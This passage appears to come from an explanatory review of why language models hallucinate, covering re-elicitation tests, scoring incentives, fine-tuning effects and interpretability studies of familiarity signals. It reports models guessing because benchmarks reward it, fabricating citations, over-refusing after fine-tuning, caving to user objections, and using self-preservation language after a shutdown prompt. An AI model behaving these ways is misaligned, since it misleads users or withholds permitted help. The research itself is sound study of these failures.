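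The researchers next tried to produce errors on questions that a model had answered correctly six times. They put various instructions before each question, including neutral ones and requests to be truthful. About 4% to 14% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the instruction and the question set. For example, Gemma correctly named a solid with five flat faces as a "pentahedron", but answered "pentagon" after an instruction to be fully correct and factual. An ordinary change to a system's standing instructions could therefore make a model fail to recall an answer it had previously given correctly.

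Simhi and colleagues used steering to check whether they had sorted the errors correctly. They averaged the model's internal activations over wrong answers and over right answers, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model was answering. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has them. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors where the model had the knowledge, and less than 8% of those where it seemed to lack it.

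The gap supports the sorting, but not strongly enough to diagnose a single answer. Steering failed on roughly four out of five errors even when the model had just answered correctly six times in a row. Questions that a model answers correctly every time are also easier, which could explain part of the gap. The small improvement on the other questions may come from lucky guesses or from facts that the model has but didn't recall under the single wording tested.

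To measure certainty, the researchers used the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Between 9% and 43% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer had high certainty, depending on the model, question set and measure. If a model wrongly answers 10% of the questions it knows the answers to, and 30% of those errors have high certainty, it makes confident errors on only 3% of the known questions. But methods that decline to answer when certainty is low did much worse on these confident errors than on errors in general.

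The study is limited because the researchers provoked the errors with instructions, and errors in ordinary use may have other causes. All the questions also had short answers. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, showed similar levels of certainty, but it is still small by current standards. The results do give good reason to test the same model that wrote the doubtful passage. Two models made largely different mistakes even on questions they could both answer, so one model's success is weak evidence about why another failed.

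### Quick tests for the other patterns

Re-elicitation changes the wording of a question, but sometimes the cause lies in the material around the question. Three quick tests can help find the cause, but they are rules of thumb, and one result is not enough to confirm it.

If the answer should have come from a document, one test is to remove the document and ask again in a new conversation. In the travel-guide example, the museum's notice gave eighteen months for the renovation, but the model wrote two years. If the model gives two years again without the notice, it is probably supplying a typical figure or something from its weights. If the answer changes, the notice had some influence, and the next step is to look for a sentence that the model misread.

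A variation keeps the document but deletes the sentence that contains the answer. A model that still gives a specific figure and attributes it to the document is filling in the missing information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses a similar check, with questions about a value that the supplied document doesn't contain.

If the answer cites a source, the tester should try to open it. The barley article by "Hartmann and Lee" may not exist, or it may exist but never mention barley. In both cases the claim about barley may still be true, so it needs a separate lookup. If the claim is false, the re-elicitation test can show whether the model gives the right answer when nobody asks for a reference.

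If the detail appeared in a story, a role-play or a long piece of prose, a tester can ask for it outside that text. For the fire in the company history, the tester could start a new conversation and ask, "What happened to the company's first workshop?" Asking whether a fire destroyed it would give the detail away. If the model no longer mentions a fire, it probably added the detail because it fit the surrounding text. If it keeps mentioning a fire, it may have learned the detail somewhere or may be making the same guess each time, and only a lookup can distinguish the two.

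In a long text, it's best to test the earliest invented detail first, because later ones may build on it. If a model writing a company history invents a fire and then an insurance payment that funded the new building, the payment may need no separate explanation.

These tests also help interpret the result of re-eliciting a claim from a longer passage. If the model answers "Bedfordshire" every time somebody asks directly where Tompion was born, it can easily recall the fact, and something in the travel-guide request or the surrounding text led to "Edinburgh". If it gives that answer to only two of ten paraphrases of the question, its recall is unreliable even without the travel guide.

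The table brings the tests together.

| What the passage contains | Test | Result | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail that should come from a document | Delete the relevant sentence and ask again | The model still gives a specific answer and attributes it to the document | Gap-filling |
| A cited source | Open the source | It doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | Attribution error |
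| A detail in a story or long text | Ask about it in a new conversation, without the text | The detail disappears | Fictional coherence |
| A wrong answer to a plain question | Try ten paraphrases | At least one right answer that is hard to guess | Recall failure |
| A wrong answer to a plain question | Try ten paraphrases, then more | No right answer | Gap-filling, or a recall failure that the test missed |

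## Why training and scoring lead models to guess

A model that fails every paraphrase of a question may lack the fact, but that doesn't explain why it names a specific wrong birthplace instead of writing "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace this guessing to two stages of development. Pretraining produces a model that states plausible details it never saw, and most of the tests developers later use to compare models give no credit for declining to answer. They base the claim about pretraining on a theorem and the claim about tests on an argument about incentives, supported by a small review of benchmarks.

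### The "is it valid?" problem

Kalai and colleagues' theorem links generating text to judging whether a finished text is valid. They show that a pretrained model that would judge validity badly must make errors when it generates text.

Take a set of plausible texts, such as every statement of the form "X's birthday is 4 March". Some are valid and the rest are errors. Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training data, which contains only valid texts, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns every text a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, the text counts as "valid". The theorem is then

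err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model puts in the wrong class ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those same texts occur in the training source.

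In a made-up example, the source mentions 100 people equally often, so there are 100 valid birthday statements and 36,400 wrong ones, ignoring leap years. A model has learned 50 of the birthdays and has no information about the others. It gives each statement it has learned a probability of 1/100 and spreads the remaining half evenly over the 18,250 possible statements about the other 50 people. Each of those gets 1/36,500, just below the threshold. The model therefore misclassifies the true statements about these 50 people, which make up a quarter of the test. With err_iiv = 0.25, |V|/|E| ≈ 0.003 and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 0.497. The actual rate is 0.499, slightly under half because a random day is occasionally right.

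The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the only misclassified texts are errors. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so each error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the misclassified texts are valid ones. Suppose these texts make up a share m of the training source, and so m/2 of the test. A calibrated model also puts a share m of its output below the threshold, give or take δ. Very little of that, at most |V|/|E|, can go to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|. So at least m − |V|/|E| − δ must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

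Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises the average of −log P. If a model generated its high-probability texts too rarely, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower this average. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the average as the factor moves away from 1, so δ is zero once no such adjustment can lower the average.

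An error-free model is still possible. If the model in the example made statements only about the 50 people it knows, it would make no errors, but δ would be 0.5, which is large enough for the bound to allow this. Under the theorem, a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones cannot both avoid errors and match its training text in this respect.

### Facts that appear only once

A second version of the theorem adds questions and counts "I don't know" as a valid reply. Kalai and colleagues apply it to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

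The error rate for such facts depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The reasoning goes back to a method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If you remove one birthday statement at random from the training data, there is a 20% chance that it was a singleton, in which case none of the remaining statements give that birthday. So roughly 20% of new questions from the same source should be about birthdays missing from the training data.

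Training can't help a model answer questions about birthdays that weren't in its training data. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the fact that the model's output doesn't depend on the missing date. The correct date could therefore be drawn at random after training, so a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model could decline to answer, but a calibrated model declines about as often as its training text does. Adding "I don't know" to that text won't solve the problem unless the phrase appears with questions the model can't answer.

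In this argument, the model makes errors on birthdays that are missing from the data. The singletons, which appear only once, are used only to estimate how many are missing. The supplement describes a calibrated learner that memorises every birthday it sees, including the singletons, yet its error rate is still close to the bound. A real model may also forget a date it saw once, which would add errors.

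"At least 20%" is a simplification for very large datasets. With N training examples and |E| wrong answers per question, the full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate for birthdays is about 18% when N is 100 million and about 8% when N is one million.

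Training text repeats capital cities so often that their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound therefore does not require models to make errors about them, and models rarely do. Models often invent references to articles, even though CVs, web pages and other articles repeat the titles of published ones, which should keep their singleton rate fairly low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that here the model may represent the data poorly, which is a separate source of error in their theory.

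In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned small, older language models on 10,000 invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when more of the facts were repeated.

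Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of T5-small, its rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. This fits the theorem, but it isn't a ready-made remedy. The same late repetition made two GPT-2 models worse, although repetition at the start of training improved their results by 8–10%. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts more often, so some of the gain could come from writing about a narrower range of subjects.

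### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it has no basis for an answer. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores more on average whenever there is some chance of being right, so a developer who picks the version of a model with the highest accuracy will tend to pick one that guesses.

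To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four widely used leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. The ten included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming tasks in SWE-bench, and the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten give no credit for declining to answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 points to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4.

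Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, and the results show how much a model's accuracy score can leave out. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 21% | 43% |

o4-mini would come first on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions said that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points, and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9 points. The same model can evidently guess or decline depending on how its instructions say answers will be scored, which is why Kalai and colleagues propose that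 benchmarks state their penalties in the question.

The review is good evidence of how prominent benchmarks score answers, but weaker evidence of why a particular chatbot guesses, because it doesn't measure how much developers rely on these scores or how a model would behave if they used others. GPT-5-mini also complicates the explanation, since OpenAI released it even though it declined most of these questions and lost accuracy as a result. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they know the pressures on a developer well, but they are also explaining a fault in their employer's products.

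The incentive to guess remains even when a model can search the web. A search may find nothing useful, and under the same rules guessing still earns a higher score on average than admitting that the search failed.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample dialogues, may also encourage guessing. If a sample answer contains a fact the model never learned, the model is trained to state something it has no basis for. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches it to fabricate.

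In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment on this question with Google's PaLM 2-S. They first sorted questions by whether the model could already answer them. They asked each question with ten different prompts, collected one low-temperature answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, and counted the fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

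The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had become worse. The researchers could fit the results closely with a straight line:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)

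Training on unknown facts made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. In an extreme case, where the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the original model had always answered correctly was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after all 50 passes.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when a model is asked a question outside its knowledge, its wrong answers tend to resemble the responses it saw for unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. If those responses are confident factual claims, the model will make similar claims. If the developer changes them to "I don't know", the model becomes more likely to say that.

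One of these studies measures the loss of facts that the model knew, and the other measures a habit of answering when the model lacks the information. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied the loss of known facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the effect in small Qwen and Llama models, where accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on known facts that were not in the training set. When they left out the unknown facts, the drop did not occur.

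They then tested whether a learned habit of answering could explain the loss. They taught a model invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. A habit of answering should do the same damage in both cases. But learning facts about the realistically named places made the model forget facts about real places, while even a million facts about random codes had almost no effect. New facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

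This is a strong argument that the habit is not the main cause of forgetting. It doesn't affect the finding by Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly.

Two remedies worked well. In self-distillation, the developer penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version of itself. This cut the loss on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The other remedy was to update only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. This preserved the old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones, so it suits a developer who only wants to teach a format or style.

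Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried removing unfamiliar facts from ordinary instruction data. For each factual claim in 3,468 sample replies, they asked the base model, not yet trained on this data, five questions and sampled two answers to each. They kept a claim if at least two questions produced the right answer and no more than two produced an answer that contradicted the claim. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed. Another model then rewrote the replies to leave out the claims that failed. The table shows how Qwen 3 4B, a small model, performed when asked for biographies of 500 people after training on either the original or the rewritten replies.

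| | Original replies | Rewritten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with support | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |

The trained model fabricated less, but it also refused half the requests and gave half as many correct facts. Most of the refusals were about people for whom the ordinary model had invented details, but on a second set of questions the trained model also refused some about well-known subjects. Part of the change may come from the rewriting step, which could turn a reply into a refusal if too little of it remained, and so gave the model examples of refusing. Becker and colleagues report that the effect also appeared when they varied only the share of known claims.

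Fine-tuning a model on facts about a company's products is therefore a risky way to prepare it to answer questions about them. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or further pretraining more suitable for adding new knowledge. A developer who must fine-tune can stop training early, remove unfamiliar facts or use self-distillation, and should test whether the model still correctly answers questions it got right before.

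### Is fabrication built into the architecture?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that use attention to relate each token to the others in the text. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that this design makes fabrication unavoidable. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they say people understand words through living in a world of time, moods and practical concerns, while a transformer relates tokens only to other tokens, so it produces coherent text whether or not that text corresponds to anything in the world. They write, "The model has no option to suspend, defer, or abstain; it must continue." In their view, retrieval and further training can hide the problem but not solve it.

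Next-token prediction doesn't check statements against the world, but a model can still continue with "I don't know" instead of making a claim. GPT-5-mini, for example, gave no answer to 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions.

Their evidence is also thin. They present seven replies from GPT-4, one of which credits Marie Curie with discovering nuclear fission in 1950. Several others are odd continuations of a story, such as a man picking up a vacuum cleaner and going to the opera, rather than false claims of fact. In an experiment, a fictional lead-in to a shutdown message made ten of twelve models use more language of self-preservation. This shows that context influences what a model writes, but it is little evidence about invented facts. Most importantly, they compare transformers with no other kind of model, so they can't show that the architecture is the cause. They propose tests that could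 provide better evidence, such as whether models confuse the order of historical events more often than other things.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) don't respond to this paper in their preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but their theorem is relevant to it. They stress that their analysis doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction. It applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of its training text. Replacing the transformer would therefore not remove the errors on one-off birthdays as long as the training goal stayed the same. In that sense, some pressure to fabricate is structural, but it comes from the training goal and the limits of the data.

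Architecture can also cause errors. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of" when the word that decides it came earlier in the sentence. If both cases are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Letter counting is a more current example, because a model that works with tokens doesn't receive the individual letters directly.

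The preprint states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. As a counterexample to wider claims of inevitability, it describes a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which answers "I don't know" to everything else. This proves that a system can avoid fabrication by declining to answer, but not that anyone can build one that does so while writing biographies, summarising contracts and answering open questions. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, likewise says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

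The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for a chatbot. It assumes that the training texts contain no errors, but all real collections contain some. Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real data to make more errors, since they also repeat mistakes from those texts. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also counts a long reply as one error however many falsehoods it contains, so it can't be used to predict how much of a biography will be wrong.

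Calibration matters more because post-training can weaken it. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers. The bound weakens as δ, the measure of miscalibration, grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0.2, it no longer requires any errors. The theorem can explain why a base model invents a botanist's birthday, but calibration to the pretraining text no longer forces a finished assistant to do so.

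## What inside the model decides between answering and declining

Training pressures explain why models guess in general, but not why the same assistant may decline one question and invent an answer to the next. To find out why, researchers look at the numbers a model computes between reading a question and writing its first word. They can also change those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

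### Reading and changing activations

For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes this list as input and adds to its values, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final version. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that appears in much of this research, the list holds 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers.

A single neuron (a unit inside a layer) rarely has one clear meaning, because most neurons take part in many unrelated tasks. Combinations of numbers are easier to interpret. For example, researchers can take the average residual stream for questions about famous people and subtract the average for questions about invented people to get a direction. The position of a new question's activations along this direction gives an estimate of how familiar the name is to the model. A probe is similar, but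 a training procedure chooses the weight of each number.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here b is a constant, and for any one token nearly all the strengths a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are zero. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is strongest and then name it, so a label such as "unknown name" is an interpretation.

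Probes and features show only that a pattern in the activations correlates with a behaviour. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the behaviour. It replaces an activation vector x with x + αd, where d is the direction being tested and α sets the size of the change. Simhi and colleagues used steering to check how they had sorted errors.

An attribution graph traces which features lead to a particular output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

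1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret.
2. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added "error nodes", which make up the difference between the replacement and the original but have no interpretation.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output, dropped the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.
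4. They tested the resulting diagram by boosting or suppressing groups of features in the original model.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph linked "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and those to features that promote the word "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

### A default that familiar names switch off

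Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced the first word of the apology and compared the resulting graph with one for Michael Jordan, the basketball player.

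1. Features that are active in almost any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
2. The parts of a name, together with a general "first names" feature, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen "can't answer" further.
3. If the model recognises the name, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress both "unknown name" and "can't answer".
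4. Meanwhile, features related to sport push the model to name a sport. With Batkin the push to decline is stronger, and with Jordan the suppression lets "Basketball" through.

This arrangement can fail when the name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model declined, and none of the "known answer" features were active.

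The researchers then changed the features in the running model.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Boost "known answer" and "known entity" | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | It sometimes gives replies such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Boost "unknown name" | It still doesn't decline |
| A paper by Batson | Boost "known answer" | It invents an answer |
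| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | It declines |

Four of these results fit the account, and they are causal evidence because the researchers changed only the features and the answer changed with them. The result in the third row doesn't fit, because boosting "unknown name" should have pushed the model towards declining. Lindsey and colleagues also needed changes that were large compared with the features' normal values, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. In the Dallas tests, for instance, they suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. If the Karpathy test worked similarly, the refusal shows that the features can influence the decision, but not that their weak normal activity produced the wrong title.

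### Directions for known and unknown names

Earlier work had found similar features in models whose weights anyone can download. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

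They then recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's score for detecting unknown entities was the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. To find a feature that worked for every kind of entity, they picked the one whose lowest score across the four kinds was highest. They did the same for known entities. The best features were in the middle layers. The known-entity feature was active on "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

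The chat version of Gemma 2 2B normally declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering along the unknown-entity direction made it decline nearly all of them, while steering along the known-entity direction made it decline slightly fewer than normal. In one case, known-entity steering made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, when it would normally have declined. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. They found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

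The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training connected an existing signal to the new behaviour of declining. They also found that the signal may affect answers through some attention heads (units within the attention layers) that normally retrieve a person's or film's attributes from the name. These heads paid less attention to unknown names, and steering along the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to known names as well.

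A model can recognise a name and still answer a question about it wrongly. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. The best one in an older Gemma 2B model scored 0.73 at separating the two, where 0.5 is chance, but this correlation doesn't show that the feature causes errors. The feature was also active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown", which suggests that it responds to missing information more generally.

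### Whether the model uses the signal

Steering at high strength can push a feature to values it never reaches on ordinary text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked whether the features found by Ferrando and colleagues also affect refusals at normal values. They first reproduced the original effect: steering raised the share of unknown-entity questions that Gemma 2 2B declined from 33% to 79%. When they then set the unknown-entity feature near the top of its normal range, only on the name, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Refusals rose by 12 points at the far higher value reached by the original steering.

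A second experiment asked about the same thing by a common name and a rare one, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common names. Copying all the activations at the name from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

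Che and Li also swapped values between questions about known entities and matching questions about unknown ones. Chat models normally decline the unknown ones more often, and the table shows how much of that difference each swap reproduced or removed. The averaged directions are the mean activations for unknown entities minus those for known ones.

| Signal | "Unknown" value put into a question about a known entity | "Known" value put into a question about an unknown entity |
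|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Averaged direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Averaged direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature results differed clearly from zero. The averaged directions did better, so familiarity seems to affect the decision through a broader pattern than the published features capture.

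The right-hand column tests the Karpathy explanation more directly, because there the model receives a false signal of familiarity. This signal removed most of the extra refusals in Gemma but hardly any in Llama. Llama may carry the same information in several places, so changing one has little effect. Similarly, when Che and Li removed a direction for refusing instructions at one token, refusals fell by about 5 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The familiarity signal may therefore have a larger effect across the whole network than the small effects in the table suggest.

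Other experiments in 2026 also found that detecting an unfamiliar name and declining to answer are partly separate. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 2 2B that separated invented entities, such as the country "Norlandia", from real ones without error. But steering along the direction between the averages for the two groups made the model decline less often, and amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to fifty times did not change refusals. A direction built from words that open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", had a stronger effect, which is less surprising because it pushes the model directly towards those words. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's replication on a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration and switching off several features increased hallucination.

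*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the clearest support. Brzezinka tested twelve models with up to 14 billion parameters on Polish people and places. In all four model families, probes distinguished real entities from invented ones before the model began its answer. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a familiarity direction at a single layer raised the refusal rate for well-known entities from 24% to 100% and lowered it for unknown ones from 73% to zero.

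Gemma-4-12B was also the only one of the twelve that declined without steering. Qwen3-14B's activations contained a signal that separated real from invented names, but the model kept answering, and only 16% of its answers were correct even for the most popular tenth of the real entities. A model can therefore fabricate even when its activations contain a signal it could use to decline. Such a model has not learned to connect the signal to a refusal, which fits the evidence that post-training determines how readily a model declines.

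### Signals of a general tendency to comply

The experiments above looked for a signal about a particular name. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead looked for neurons that are active when a model gives a wrong answer on any topic. For each of six models, they sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. At the answer tokens, they divided the size of each neuron's output by the size of its layer's total output. They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these values, with a penalty that drives most neurons' weights to zero. Fewer than one in a thousand neurons kept a positive weight, and the paper calls these "H-Neurons".

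The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent for four of the models. The figures in brackets are the accuracy with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The invented entities include a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Model | General questions (TriviaQA) | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |
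| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |

Detection also worked in the largest models, but in Llama 3.1 8B it worked worse than detection using random neurons on invented entities, the study's purest case of gap-filling. The classifiers still worked on the base versions of the models, so the pattern probably arose during pretraining.

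To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (for example, that cats have feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers call this over-compliance and suggest that fabrication is one form of it. The effect was smaller on average in the three larger models, and in some tests compliance fell at intermediate factors.

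These tests measured compliance, not how often the models invented answers to ordinary questions, so the evidence that the neurons cause fabrication is indirect. Retrieval systems also need a model to follow text in the prompt when that text is correct, and suppressing the neurons could make it do so less. Gao and colleagues concede that simple suppression isn't an effective remedy.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version. Detection still worked, although it was weak on one of the three question sets. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in the other. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the models may have declined more often, made more mistakes, or both.

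The selected neurons were also partly interchangeable. Of the 22 neurons chosen across three question sets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out, and none were chosen for both biomedical and web questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that different fields involve different neurons, and that a detector trained on one field can do worse than chance on another. Cavus and colleagues, however, found some transfer between all their question sets. On balance, the neurons are useful for detecting the kind of errors they were selected on, but there is little reason to regard them as a fixed "hallucination centre".

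Anthropic's work on persona vectors, also from 2025, treats hallucination as a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery or hallucination, and automatically extracts a matching direction from the model's activations. Steering against the direction suppresses the trait. Developers can also find training examples likely to make a model hallucinate more by measuring how far each example moves the activations along the direction. Such a direction could help explain why one version of a model invents more than another. It would be less useful for explaining a single wrong birth date, because it represents a general tendency rather than the model's knowledge of a particular fact.

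### How much gap-filling this explains

The familiar-name circuit plausibly explains one kind of gap-filling, in which a model declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people but invents details about people it recognises. The evidence that a familiarity signal exists is strong, though mostly correlational. Steering experiments show that altering such a signal can change whether some models decline. The claim that a misfiring signal causes models to invent details in ordinary use rests mainly on the Karpathy example and a few related prompts.

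Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that the published cases are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. Ferrando and colleagues found that attention heads draw less information from unfamiliar names, but the graphs cannot explain why because the method takes attention patterns as given.

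The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and questions. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku has a traced circuit, and the familiarity experiments on open models used none larger than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all of these experiments used short questions about a named person, place or work. They don't show what happens when a model fills in a figure missing from a contract, or when it writes several paragraphs of thinking before it answers.

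Someone who doubts a model's answer about a well-known person can try a rough test based on the circuit by asking the same question about an invented name in a new conversation. If the model declines there but keeps giving a specific wrong answer about the real person, the familiar name may be why it guesses instead of declining. If it also invents an answer for the made-up name, familiarity is unlikely to be the main problem, and the model probably needs a stronger tendency to decline.

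## Getting a model to decline when it does not know

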